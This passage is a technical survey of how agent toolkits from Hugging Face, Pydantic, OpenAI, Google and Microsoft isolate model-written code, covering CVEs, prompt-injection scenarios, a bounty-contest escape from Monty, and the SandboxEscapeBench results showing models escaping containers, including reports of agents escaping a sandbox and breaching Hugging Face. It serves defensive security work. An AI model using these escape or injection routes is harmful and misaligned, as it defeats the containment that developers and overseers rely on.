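### smolagents' WebAssembly executor

Hugging Face added an executor built on Pyodide and Deno in smolagents 1.20.0, in mid-2025. Hugging Face promised "no host access" in the announcement but also called the executor an initial version with known limitations. The executor started Deno with only the permissions it needed, and developers could grant more. Version 1.21.0, released a few weeks later, blocked calls to dunder methods in the local interpreter, but Hugging Face still told developers to use Docker, E2B or WebAssembly for untrusted code. JFrog also suggested the WebAssembly executor in *JFSA-2025-001434277*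 (2025).

Hugging Face still included the executor in version 1.25.0, released in May 2026, and claimed "strong isolation guarantees" for it in that release's manual. The manual for 1.26.0 omits it. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a reason, but Pydantic had abandoned the same combination of Pyodide and Deno in January, which may have influenced the decision. Developers who followed JFrog's advice now have to choose Docker or a hosted service when they upgrade.

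### mcp-run-python and its permissions

Pydantic's first tool, mcp-run-python, was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In *MCP Run Python* (April 2025), the programmer Simon Willison described it as a Deno process running Pyodide in a WebAssembly sandbox. In Pydantic's example, a user asks how many days lie between two dates, the model writes a short program, and the server runs it and returns the answer.

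The server needed network access to download Python packages, and permission to read and write the folder that held them, according to MagicSlides' *Python Sandbox* (2025), a copy of Pydantic's early instructions. The model's code ran in the same process, so it could presumably alter a package that a later program would load. Pydantic later had Deno install the packages with permission to write to the folder, then restart with read-only access to run the model's code.

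The network permission remained a problem. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001653029* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25904, also found by Nehorai, which let generated code connect to services on the host's local address. In the demonstration, a four-line Python program in the sandbox fetches a page from a web server that accepts connections only from the same machine. Developers often leave databases and control panels without a password at that address because they assume only local programs can connect. This is also server-side request forgery, but here the developer didn't have to authorise a networking library.

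The bridge caused CVE-2026-25905. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), the server ran Python without restricting access to the `js` module, so a program could change the JavaScript environment around it and take over the server. Suppose an attacker's web page makes an agent run a program that replaces a JavaScript function the server uses to return results. When the user later asks for the total of some invoices, the server can return a figure the attacker chose, even though the program the model writes to add them up is harmless.

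OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) calls this flaw critical but rates its severity at only 5.8. The score is based on the assumption that an attack would be difficult and do limited damage. A 5.8 is reasonable for a server that does arithmetic for one person, but too low if other agents rely on its answers.

### Why Pydantic retired it

Pydantic archived the project on 30 January 2026, ten days before both CVEs became public, and neither flaw is likely to be fixed. The retirement notice in Pydantic's *MCP Run Python* had already described the main problem. Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript, so it can read or write any file the runtime can and interfere with later programs. It can also use up the machine's memory, because Deno has no good way to limit it. According to the notice, Pyodide and Deno were behaving as advertised, and their developers had not designed them as sandboxes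 for untrusted code.

Pydantic concluded that Pyodide offered no safe way to run Python "with reasonable latency". Starting a fresh runtime for every program would stop one program from interfering with the next, but Pydantic measured Pyodide's start-up time at 2.8 seconds, against about 0.2 seconds for a Docker container. GCVE's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) lists two remedies. A developer can change the source code to disable the bridge, or move the whole server into something like a separate container, but a developer who needs a container anyway gains little from Pyodide.

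### How Monty runs a program

In early 2026, Pydantic released Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust. Pydantic wrote it from scratch instead of restricting CPython. Monty translates Python source into its own instructions and runs them itself.

In an example from Pydantic's *Security Model*, a developer supplies a function, `get_price`, that looks up a product's price, and the generated code is `get_price('B2') * 2`. Monty runs it like this:

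1. It parses the code and rejects any syntax it doesn't support, before running anything.
2. It starts the program and reaches `get_price`, which isn't defined in the sandbox but is on the developer's list of supplied functions.
3. It pauses and sends the function's name and the argument "B2" to the application.
4. The application runs the real function on the host and sends back the price, 12.
5. Monty resumes, doubles the price and returns 24.

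File access works the same way. Monty has no code for opening a file, so it pauses and outputs a description of the requested file, and a separate component on the host controls whether the program gets it. Unless the developer allows it, a program can't read files or environment variables, connect to the network or start other programs. It can read the clock and use the operating system's source of random numbers, and the developer can turn off both.

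### Why Monty is not a filter

smolagents' local interpreter also carries out a program one operation at a time, but it works with real Python objects, whose attributes lead to the rest of the host process. Monty's objects have only the attributes that Pydantic has written for them. A function in CPython links to the global variables of its module, for example. In Monty, according to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*, it has two attributes, both about type annotations. Monty keeps its own records in Rust, so a program can't edit them as Eric-z's attacks edited the import allowlist in smolagents.

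This lets Monty include features that a filter has to block. `exec` and `eval` were on PALChain's blocklist from the start. An earlier edition of Pydantic's Monty documentation, *The Python Subset*, listed both as missing, but Pydantic has since added them. Monty runs the code passed to them under the same limits as the program that called them. It also supports `with` blocks and custom `__str__` methods, two of the features Eric-z used against smolagents.

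### What Monty leaves out

At its release, Monty had no classes and only four standard-library modules. It now supports simple classes and, according to Pydantic's *Limitations*, 32 modules, most of them incomplete. Programs still can't use `yield` or `del`, define their own exceptions or put decorators on methods. Pydantic left out modules such as `subprocess`, `socket` and `ctypes` because they would breach the sandbox, while others, such as `enum`, are unfinished.

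Monty's most serious omission is support for third-party packages. Model-written code can't use pandas to analyse a table, as it can in LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine. The developer would have to provide functions that call pandas on the host.

For programs that mainly call tools, the smaller language seems to be enough. In October 2026, Pydantic ran eight models on five applications, first with structured tool calls and then with code that ran in Monty. According to Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, seven of the models succeeded more often on long tasks when they wrote code, and the eighth completed every long task either way. The largest gain was from 14% to 58%. Pydantic sells a hosted version of Monty and built the applications on its own toolkit, so these tasks probably suit Monty better than most. But missing features would have caused failures, and four of the eight models had no failures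 when they wrote code.

### The functions a developer supplies

Functions supplied by the developer run on the host with the application's full rights, so they are the most likely weak point. If a developer supplies a function that fetches any web address, the generated code can use it to reach the company's internal network, just as it can in smolagents when the developer authorises `requests`. Pydantic says it can't guarantee the safety of the functions developers supply, and tells them to check every argument as untrusted input.

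Monty limits accidental exposure. A developer can pass in a bank account object and allow the program to read the balance and call `withdraw`, but not `close`. If an allowed method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has written rules for that object too. In Agenta, by contrast, permission to use numpy also gave access to everything numpy had imported. A developer can also let a program use a folder on the host. Monty opens that folder once and looks up every file relative to it, so a path containing ".." can't reach files outside it.

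### Hack Monty: an escape in less than 48 hours

In *Hack Monty*, Colvin (2026) offered $5,000 on 20 April to anyone who could escape from Monty on a public server. The server held a secret in an environment variable, protected only by Monty. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs read the secret in less than 48 hours.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty postmortem* traces the escape to two bugs. One was in the garbage collector, the part of an interpreter that frees the memory of objects a program no longer uses. Monty's collector starts from a set of objects in use, follows their links and frees everything it doesn't reach. Pydantic had left some objects out of the starting set, including a list that Monty was sorting.

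Python lets a program supply a function that decides the sorting order. The attacker's function triggered the garbage collector during the sort. The collector freed the list being sorted, and the program put its own data in the same memory. Monty continued to treat that data as the list, which let the attacker run commands on the server.

Rust normally prevents this kind of error, but programmers can turn off some of its checks in sections marked `unsafe`. Monty used such a section to handle objects that refer to each other, and that code relied on the collector never freeing an object in use. Without this second bug, Pydantic says, the mistake in the collector would probably have caused only a crash.

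Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 by adding the missing objects to the starting set, and checked its other `unsafe` sections. It acknowledged that the collector's design still allows the same mistake. Each feature Pydantic adds to Monty is another chance to make it. But finding a memory error like this takes far more skill than finding a name missing from a blocklist, and Pydantic can fix the error without banning any Python feature.

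A further $300 went to Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, for a weakness in the contest's file system that didn't expose the secret. Pydantic pointed out that the server had received almost 1.5 million requests. These came from about 650 addresses, and their number is weak evidence of security because one person with a script can send thousands of similar programs.

Pydantic offered $10,000 for a second round at the end of May, with money from Hugging Face and the software company Prefect. Both use Monty in their products. Nobody escaped, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, though people reported crashes and problems with resource limits. A third round, with a prize of up to $20,000, ran through August, but Pydantic doesn't appear to have announced its outcome. The company now runs a continuous bounty programme.

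### A separate process for the interpreter

Kwan's attack was especially serious because Monty ran inside the application's own process at the time. In the announcement of the second round, Pydantic quoted Prefect's warning that in this arrangement "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic has since moved Monty into worker processes that start with no environment variables, so API keys in the application's environment variables never enter the workers' memory. The application treats every message from a worker as untrusted and replaces any worker that crashes.

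This is an improvement, but Monty adds no container or filter on requests to the operating system. Code that escaped from the interpreter would therefore run with the user's rights, as in PraisonAI's subprocess, and could read the user's files. A worker also serves up to 1,000 sessions by default before Pydantic's software replaces it, so code that compromised a worker could spy on later users. Pydantic advises developers to lower the number to one if their users don't trust each other. Local workers also have no overall time limit by default, so developers have to set one.

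An application can save a paused program and resume it later, for instance after a person approves an action. Loading a saved program carries some of the same risk as loading a pickle, because the file contains resource limits and can request calls to the developer's functions. Pydantic tells developers to load only files they can prove are unaltered.

For stronger isolation, a developer can run Monty on another machine or pay for Pydantic's hosted version, so that code that escapes the interpreter doesn't reach the application's host. A developer can also put a memory boundary around the interpreter by compiling Monty to WebAssembly, as Willison did in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for agents that install packages or run build tools, because Monty doesn't provide an operating system.

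## OpenAI Agents SDK: separating the agent loop from the machine that runs code

Monty suits programs that mostly call tools. An agent that installs packages or repairs a codebase needs an operating system, and in April 2026 OpenAI redesigned its Agents SDK for this kind of work. The SDK lets the model run any shell command, and OpenAI's guides describe no filter on what the model writes. Safety therefore depends on where the commands run and what they can reach from there, both of which the developer decides. In OpenAI's first example, the commands run on the developer's own machine.

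### Code tools in 2025

OpenAI launched the SDK in March 2025. Release Alert's *openai/openai-agents-python*, a page that tracks the SDK's versions, dates version 0.0.3 to 11 March. Tools for running code came later. According to OpenAI's *Releases*, version 0.0.16 added a code interpreter and a local shell.

With the code interpreter, OpenAI runs the model's Python in a container on its own servers rather than on the host. With the local shell, the SDK passes the model's command to a function the developer has written. The SDK doesn't control whether that function runs the command in a container or directly on the host.

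This made the developer's responsibility clear, because no command ran until the developer had written the function. But the shortest working function passes the command to the host's own shell, and a developer who wanted a sandbox had to build one. In *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (15 April 2026), OpenAI said built-in sandboxes would save developers from having to put this layer together themselves.

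### Harness and compute

The new design splits an agent into two parts. The harness runs in the developer's application, holds the credentials and approvals, and keeps a record of the run. The other part, which OpenAI calls "compute", is the sandbox where the model's commands run and its files are stored.

OpenAI argues that developers should assume attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, so credentials shouldn't be kept where model-written code runs. The remote executors in smolagents follow the same principle, but Hugging Face had suggested that teams of agents run with the whole application, including its access token, inside the sandbox. In its guide *Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI calls that arrangement convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts the agent loop and the model's commands inside the same boundary.

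A developer works with four pieces:

- A SandboxAgent is an ordinary agent with extra settings for the sandbox. By default, its model can run shell commands and edit files.
- A manifest lists what a new workspace should contain, such as files, code repositories, cloud storage, environment variables and user accounts. The paths of its entries are relative to the workspace. They can't be absolute or use ".." to climb out of it.
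- A sandbox client creates the workspace on the host, in a Docker container or at a hosted service.
- A sandbox session is the live workspace, in which commands run and files change.

The agent's definition usually stays the same when the developer switches clients, which makes it easy to move from a laptop to a production server. However, the definition doesn't show how well the agent's commands are isolated, because that depends on the client, which the developer names separately for each run.

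OpenAI announced the new features as generally available, but the release notes for the same version, *pypi openai-agents 0.14.0*, list sandbox agents as a beta.

### A run from start to finish

In one of the guide's examples, a company wants a customer called Northwind Health to renew its contract. The manifest contains two short files, one about the account and one about delivery risks. The user asks what is blocking the renewal and which two actions to take next. The run goes like this:

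1. The harness looks for a workspace. It reuses a live session if the developer supplies one, and otherwise tries any saved state. Here there is neither, so the client creates a new workspace containing the two files.
2. The harness assembles the model's instructions. They start with OpenAI's standard text about sandboxes, followed by the developer's instructions, notes on the available tools and storage, and a list of the files.
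3. The harness calls the model, using the developer's API key. The model replies with a structured tool call containing a shell command, for example one that prints both files.
4. The harness passes the command to the session, after a person has approved it if the developer requires that. The session runs it and returns the output.
5. The harness sends the output to the model. The model learns that the security questionnaire is incomplete and that the customer's procurement team needs the final legal wording by 1 April.
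6. The model asks for more commands or writes its answer. The harness then gives the answer to the application and closes the session.

The command's output is text, so the pickle problem in smolagents doesn't arise at this step. The text can still contain a prompt injection, for example if the file about delivery risks came from the customer.

### Secrets inside and outside the sandbox

In this run, the API key never enters the sandbox. But many real tasks need a secret there, such as the password for a company's private package server. The developer can put it in the manifest as an environment variable, but any command in the sandbox can read it. OpenAI advises developers to use the hosted provider's secrets system if it has one, to limit each storage credential to the storage it is needed for, and to keep secrets out of prompts and task files.

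According to OpenAI's *Concepts*, the SDK also saves a manifest's environment values as part of the sandbox state unless the developer marks them as ephemeral. Not saving them by default would be safer for passwords, because a developer who forgets to mark a password as ephemeral leaves a copy of it wherever the application stores that state.

Cloud storage needs similar care, because a program that mounts it from inside the container presumably needs the storage credentials there too. Developers using Docker can instead have Docker attach the storage before the container starts.

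Ideally, the sandbox never holds the real secret, as Red Hat recommends. OpenAI tells developers using its Agents API, a separate product in which OpenAI runs the harness, to keep their API key outside the sandbox. In the SDK, OpenAI leaves general secret storage to the provider.

### What a snapshot restores

OpenAI's announcement says that losing a container doesn't mean losing the run. The SDK can do this because it saves the agent's progress and its files separately:

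- RunState holds the harness's side, including the conversation, the approvals and which agent is active.
- Session state holds what the client needs to reconnect to an existing sandbox.
- A snapshot holds the workspace's files, which the client can copy into a new sandbox.

If a container fails an hour into a task, the harness still has a record of what the model has done, and a new container can start with the files from the last snapshot. The snapshot leaves out mounted cloud storage, so the client has to attach that again. Whether the old sandbox still exists depends on the client. The Daytona client, for example, deletes it when a session shuts down unless the developer asks for a pause.

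A fresh container gives the agent a clean operating system, but files restored from the snapshot may still contain malicious changes. If an injected command altered a build script before the snapshot, the agent may run the altered script again.

The optional memory feature could make an attack last even longer. After a run, it saves lessons to files, and the SDK adds a summary of them to the model's instructions at the start of later runs. An attacker who gets a false lesson into that summary can influence tasks unrelated to the original file. Developers whose agents read text from strangers would be safer leaving memory off or making it read-only.

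A manifest applies only to new sandboxes. If a developer removes a file of customer records from the manifest, the file will still be in any sandbox that the harness resumes or fills from an older snapshot.

### Unix-local, Docker and hosted clients

The table follows OpenAI's *Sandbox clients*, a guide to choosing between them.

| | Unix-local | Docker | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A workspace folder on the host | A container on the developer's machine | The provider's machines |
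| What it needs | macOS or Linux | Docker | An account with a provider |
| Isolation that OpenAI describes | None beyond the workspace | "Basic container isolation" | Depends on the provider |
| OpenAI's suggested use | Quick local development | Local work that needs a container or a particular image | Production |

The SDK supports seven hosted providers: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. Some may use virtual machines, as Blaxel does, and others containers, so the label "hosted" doesn't indicate how strong the isolation is. Using a hosted provider moves the commands away from the developer's own files, but it also sends the workspace to another company.

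### An "isolated" sandbox on the host

*Sandbox Agents* defines a sandbox as an "isolated, Unix-like execution environment". On the package page for version 0.26.0, released on 24 November, OpenAI (2026) describes sandbox agents as preconfigured to work with a container. But the guide's first complete example uses the Unix-local client, which doesn't provide a container, and so does the example in the April announcement. The guide offers container isolation only later, when it covers Docker.

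*Concepts* is more exact, explaining that the boundary depends on the client, that Unix-local sessions run "in a local workspace on the host", and that Docker and hosted clients isolate more strongly. The guides mention two limits that apply to the Unix-local client. The SDK's file-editing tool uses paths relative to the workspace, and the developer can run the model's commands under another user account if the host can switch to it. The ban on ".." covers manifest entries, and OpenAI doesn't extend it to the commands a model writes.

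None of these guides says that the operating system will stop a Unix-local command from reading the user's other files or connecting to the network. The client may apply restrictions that the guides don't mention, but it is safer to assume that a command can do anything the application's user account can do, as in PraisonAI's subprocess. A separate user account with few rights would reduce the damage a command could do.

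OpenAI already had a stronger design for local commands in Codex CLI, its coding agent, which also runs on the developer's machine. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) explains that Codex CLI uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and combines Landlock on Linux with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen requests from a program. Commands can write only to folders the user has approved and have no outgoing network access by default. The same protections would suit the Unix-local client, which also runs on macOS and Linux.

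A plainer name than "UnixLocalSandboxClient" would also help. Although the name includes "Local", a developer who sees "Sandbox" could reasonably expect a barrier. Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit, keeps its code for working directly on the host in a file called "not_a_sandbox_local_environment".

In OpenAI's favour, a developer who wants the SDK to create a session has to name a client, whereas smolagents uses its local interpreter unless the developer chooses something else. OpenAI also recommends the Unix-local client only for local development. When the developer wrote the files and the model is reputable, the main danger is an accident, and a temporary folder prevents many accidents from affecting the developer's real work.

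### The rule about failing early

In *Sandbox clients*, OpenAI says that a client which can't enforce part of a manifest "should fail early" instead of silently ignoring it. The rule covers user identities, storage mounts, and file permissions and similar settings. For example, if a manifest asks for a storage folder that commands can read but not change, and the provider can't make the folder read-only, the client should refuse to start. Otherwise, the developer would believe that the data was safe from changes when it wasn't.

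CrewAI and PraisonAI both got this wrong, because their tools replaced a missing sandbox with a weaker one and continued. OpenAI's rule is right, but the word "should" doesn't guarantee that every client follows it. A developer can test a client by requesting a setting it doesn't support.

The rule also can't protect a developer who selects the wrong client. One of OpenAI's own examples makes this mistake easy, because it uses the Docker client only if an environment variable called `USE_DOCKER` has a value, and otherwise uses the Unix-local client. If a team moves to a new server and forgets to copy the variable, every command runs directly on the new host. No client has failed, so the agent keeps answering as before. Selecting Docker when the variable is missing would remove the problem.

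### A repaired boundary and the lack of CVEs

Manifests also had a weakness in the first weeks. The ban on absolute paths applied only to a file's destination in the workspace, so a manifest entry could still copy any file on the host that the application could read.

This is harmless if the developer writes the manifest. But if an application lets customers name the document for the agent to study and puts that name into the manifest, a customer could name the application's own password file. The SDK would then copy that file into the sandbox, where the agent could print it.

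OpenAI changed this in May 2026. According to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.17.0*, the SDK now copies files only from a base directory, normally the folder where the application is running, unless the developer grants access to another path. The notes say this "closes a local artifact boundary issue" and warn developers not to use a model's output to set these grants. The default still exposes any secrets in that folder, as CrewAI's mounted directory did.

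Nobody appears to have published a CVE for the SDK itself, so a scanner that relies on the CVE catalogue would not flag versions 0.14 to 0.16, which lack the fix. The absence of CVEs is also weak evidence that the SDK is secure, because sandbox agents are less than eight months old and a flaw that lets commands escape a container would normally be recorded under Docker, the Linux kernel or the hosted provider.

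Codex CLI does have a CVE for a flaw in its sandbox. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-59532*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could accept a folder name produced by the model as the place where commands were allowed to write, even if that folder was outside the user's project. The operating system would then have enforced the wrong boundary. The SDK's warning about grants is meant to prevent the same kind of mistake, in which the model helps set the limits on its own commands.

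### Testing whether models can escape containers

The Docker client's protection depends on how well the container confines the code it runs. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute released a test of this called SandboxEscapeBench. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks in which a model with a shell inside a container must read a file outside it. The researchers run the container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

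The researchers put a publicly known weakness in each container. Four tasks concern Kubernetes and related software for managing many containers, eight concern a container's settings or the software that runs it, and six concern the kernel or how it separates containers. Security experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. The researchers tell the model to escape but don't tell it which weakness is present. It gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per attempt.

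OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the first models tested:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weaknesses | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Settings that give the container too much power, such as control of Docker or write access to a host folder | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive permissions, and known flaws in the kernel or the software that starts containers | 40% each |
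| 4–5 | 5 | Complex known flaws in the kernel and in software for managing containers | None |

The paper describes success on the easiest tasks as "high" without giving a single figure. "Nearly every attempt" follows from the overall averages of 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Claude Opus 4.5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, averaging 16%.

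The easiest escapes matter most to developers because they come from ordinary configuration mistakes. A developer using the SDK's Docker client could allow one by mounting a folder of the host's system settings and letting the agent write to it. The SDK lets developers make such mounts read-only, and they should do so unless the agent needs to change the files. Keeping Docker's own controls out of the container prevents another easy escape.

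GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but averaged only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Its reluctance probably contributed too, since it stopped before using its budget in 92% of its failures. Such reluctance is not a reliable safeguard for someone relying on a container, because models that refused at one point often carried on later.

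Money is hardly a barrier either, since many attempts cost about a dollar. Success rose steadily as the researchers allowed more tokens. In another experiment, telling the models which weakness to look for roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but helped GPT-5 only a little. An attacker could include the same kind of hint in a prompt injection.

### A model that solved every task

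Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had added results for newer models to the paper, and the zeros in the table were out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, escaped at least once in every task, including the five in which the earlier models had never escaped. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the model's attack had damaged it.

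The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. The cause of the improvement hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker can also pay for more tokens.

The researchers told the models to escape, left a known weakness in every container and didn't monitor the attempts, so these results don't show that a model can escape from any container. Many of the kernel flaws date from 2016 to 2022, and a machine with current updates no longer has them. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an agent tries to escape when its user has asked for something else. It does show that developers can no longer leave old flaws unrepaired on the assumption that only a specialist could exploit them. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as "insufficient by default".

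### One kernel for everyone

Updates and careful settings remove known weaknesses, but a container still shares the host's kernel, which controls what each container can access. An attacker who uses a flaw to take control of the kernel can therefore reach the host and every other container on it.

An attacker who takes control of a virtual machine's kernel must find a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. The hypervisor handles far fewer kinds of request than a full kernel, so there are fewer places to look for a flaw.

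The danger also exists outside benchmarks. During the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the agents also identified a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux machine hosting their test environment, according to OpenAI's technical report as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. A developer using the SDK can follow this advice by running the Docker client on a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value, or by choosing a hosted provider that gives each sandbox its own virtual machine. The extra layer needs more memory and some setup. This is well worth it for an agent that runs commands after reading strangers' documents,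 but hard to justify for one that summarises its owner's notes.

### An open network

Even a virtual machine that code can't escape wouldn't protect the files inside it. In the Northwind example, an injected command could send both files to an attacker's server from inside the machine.

Network access can also help a model escape. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models bypassed the intended weakness in some tasks by connecting from the container to the virtual machine around it and logging in with default credentials. The researchers had to close that route before they could measure the intended weaknesses.

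As OpenAI describes it, a manifest has no setting for blocking the network. The developer has to block it through Docker or the hosted provider, and Docker containers can make outgoing connections by default. The rule about failing early doesn't help, because a client can't reject a restriction that the developer can't request in the manifest.

OpenAI gives firmer advice for the Agents API. It tells developers to run the work in isolated compute such as virtual machines, allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, and use separate environments for users who mustn't share data. The same measures suit the SDK. For the Northwind agent, the list of approved addresses could be empty, because the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. An agent that builds software might need only a package server on its list.

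Each approved server still needs protection, because code in the sandbox can attack it. In the July incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages.

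## Google and Microsoft: a choice of executors, from unsafe local to hosted

OpenAI's SDK leaves the developer to decide where a model's commands run. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit for teams of agents, do the same for the programs a model writes. Each offers several executors, components that run the model's code in a particular place and return the output. In 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in another of its toolkits, Semantic Kernel, that the choice of executor couldn't prevent. In one, a search feature ran Python without an executor. The other let an attacker write files to the host even though the code ran in a hosted sandbox.

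### Google's executors

Suppose a user gives an ADK agent a table of sales and asks for the average. The model writes a short program in its reply, between markers. ADK uses the markers to find the program, passes it to the executor and returns the printed output to the model.

| Executor | Where the code runs | What separates it from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Google's model service | The host never runs the code |
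| Unsafe local | A process on the host | Nothing |
| Container | A container the developer supplies | The container's own files and processes, but a shared kernel |
| Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) | Containers on Google's cloud | A separate machine, usually with gVisor |
| Agent Runtime | A hosted sandbox on Google's cloud | A separate machine and Google's own isolation |

The choice of executor depends partly on the programming language and the model. Google lists built-in, container and cloud executors for ADK's Java edition, but not the unsafe local executor that the TypeScript edition has. According to Google's *Class BuiltInCodeExecutor*, the built-in executor works only with Gemini 2.0 and later. Developers who use another company's model have to choose a different executor, and the local one needs the least setup.

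Google's examples specify an executor in the code that creates the agent, and a calculator sample that adk-labs reproduces uses the built-in executor. An agent without an executor presumably runs no code, which makes Google's examples a better starting point than the smolagents quick-start.

A toolkit that looks for programs between markers could run a script that the model only quoted, such as one from a web forum that a user asked the agent to explain. If the toolkit runs code on the host, a stranger's code could run there without any prompt injection.

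### Fresh containers and sandboxes that keep their memory

Google recommends the GKE executor for production systems on GKE that need strong isolation. It recommends running the executor in "sandbox" mode, but the default is the older "job" mode. Despite its name, job mode also isolates code, by starting a new container under gVisor for each program. It reads the output from the container's log and then deletes the container. By default, a program gets at most half a processor, 512 megabytes of memory and five minutes. Sandbox mode starts faster because it uses sandboxes that are already running, but its isolation depends on the template the developer has installed.

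The hosted sandbox in Google's *Agent Runtime Code Execution tool for ADK* keeps variables, files and imported modules from one program to the next, so an agent can load a large data file once and answer many questions about it. According to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, a sandbox can keep its memory for up to 14 days.

A hostile program can exploit this by changing a function that a later, harmless program will use, much as an attacker could with Pydantic's mcp-run-python. Google's sample also hardcodes the name of one existing sandbox into the agent, which uses that sandbox for every call. If the agent serves many customers, their programs would apparently share the same variables and files. The developer can avoid this by giving each customer a separate sandbox.

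Google is inconsistent about how strong this sandbox is. The ADK page describes "process-level isolation", normally the weakest kind, while Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* describes "secure container sandboxing" that keeps malicious code away from credentials. The second description is probably more accurate, because running customers' code as ordinary processes on shared machines would be very risky for a cloud company.

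Google lists no network settings for the GKE executor, so developers who want to block outgoing connections have to do it in the cluster. In a reference design from August 2026, Google runs all generated code under gVisor with no outgoing network access. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* adds that the design stops any program after five seconds. A sandbox alone can't stop a manipulated agent from issuing a $10,000 refund through an ordinary payment tool, so the design also checks the agent's requests to other systems against fixed rules, such as a limit on transactions.

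### AutoGen's change of default

AutoGen's code-executing agents originally had execution turned on by default and ran generated code on the host where AutoGen was running, unless the developer chose otherwise. In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that new users could easily overlook the risk and made Docker the default in version 0.2.8.

From that version, AutoGen raised an error if Docker wasn't running, so the developer had to start Docker or explicitly choose local execution. Microsoft made this change knowing it would break existing applications. AutoGen was failing closed more than two years before researchers reported CrewAI's fallback.

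Developers could turn Docker off for one agent with `use_docker=False`, or for all agents by setting the environment variable `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` to False. AutoGen's default is safer than the one in OpenAI's `USE_DOCKER` example, because code still runs in a container if the variable is not set.

The one exception was that if the whole application was already in a container, AutoGen ran the generated code there instead of starting another. That protects the host's files, but not the application's API keys, which are in the same container as the code.

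A later version of AutoGen includes a helper function that uses Docker if it is available and otherwise falls back to the local executor with a warning, according to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors*. Unlike CrewAI's fallback, which had a Python filter, AutoGen's local executor runs all commands on the host machine, as Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor* explains. Developers who need isolation should create the Docker executor themselves instead of relying on this function.

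Microsoft's TaskWeaver toolkit turns every user request into code. *Code Execution* describes containers as the toolkit's default way to run that code, and developers who want local mode must select it in a settings file.

An executor can isolate only the code it runs. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a series of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for building prototypes, that let a web page run code on the machine hosting an agent. The flaws were outside AutoGen's executors, so selecting Docker for generated code would not have fixed them.

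### Does "unsafe" in a name help?

Google's *Class UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor* warns that the executor has no sandboxing or security restrictions and that developers should use it "only for trusted code". The executor accepts JavaScript, Python and shell commands. On Windows, it can also start PowerShell in a way that bypasses the usual policy on running scripts.

Nobody appears to have measured whether such names change what developers choose. Their advantage over a warning in a manual is that they appear in the application's source code, where a colleague reviewing the code will see them and a security team can search for them across a company's projects. They help a beginner working alone less, because the unsafe executor gives the right answer on the first try and someone who has copied it from a tutorial has little reason to replace it.

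The warning is also easy to misunderstand, because developers may assume they can trust any code from a well-known model. A name such as "RunsOnYourComputer" would describe the danger more precisely.

Other programmers' ports of ADK handle local code execution differently. adk-rs, a Rust port, calls its equivalent LocalCodeExecutor and uses the documentation to warn that it is not a sandbox. Erlang ADK's *External sandbox code execution* describes a version with no local executor, so developers must connect their own sandbox before an agent can run arbitrary code.

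Microsoft changed AutoGen's default after deciding that new users were overlooking the risk. The safer default also protects people who never read the documentation or notice a class name. Microsoft relied on its own judgement rather than an experiment, but the decision seems right. An alarming name is most useful for an exception that a developer has to request, like LangChain's allow_dangerous_code.

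### CVE-2026-26030: a hotel search that ran Python

Names and defaults don't help developers who don't know that a feature runs code. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a demonstration of a hotel-search agent built with Semantic Kernel, an open-source toolkit with more than 27,000 stars on GitHub. The developer had stored the hotels in the toolkit's in-memory vector store, a database that finds records with similar meanings, and given the model a function called `search_hotels`.

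This is a structured tool call. The model supplies the name of a city and writes no program. But Semantic Kernel then did the following:

1. It inserted the city into a line of Python, such as `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. This line defines a small function that tests whether a hotel is in Paris.
2. It parsed the line into an AST and checked it for forbidden operations.
3. It turned the line into a working function with `eval`.
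4. It used the function to select hotels, then ranked them by how well they matched the request.

Semantic Kernel didn't check the city name for quotation marks. If the name contained one, Python treated the mark as the end of the name and the text after it as code. Microsoft compares this to early web applications that inserted users' text directly into database commands.

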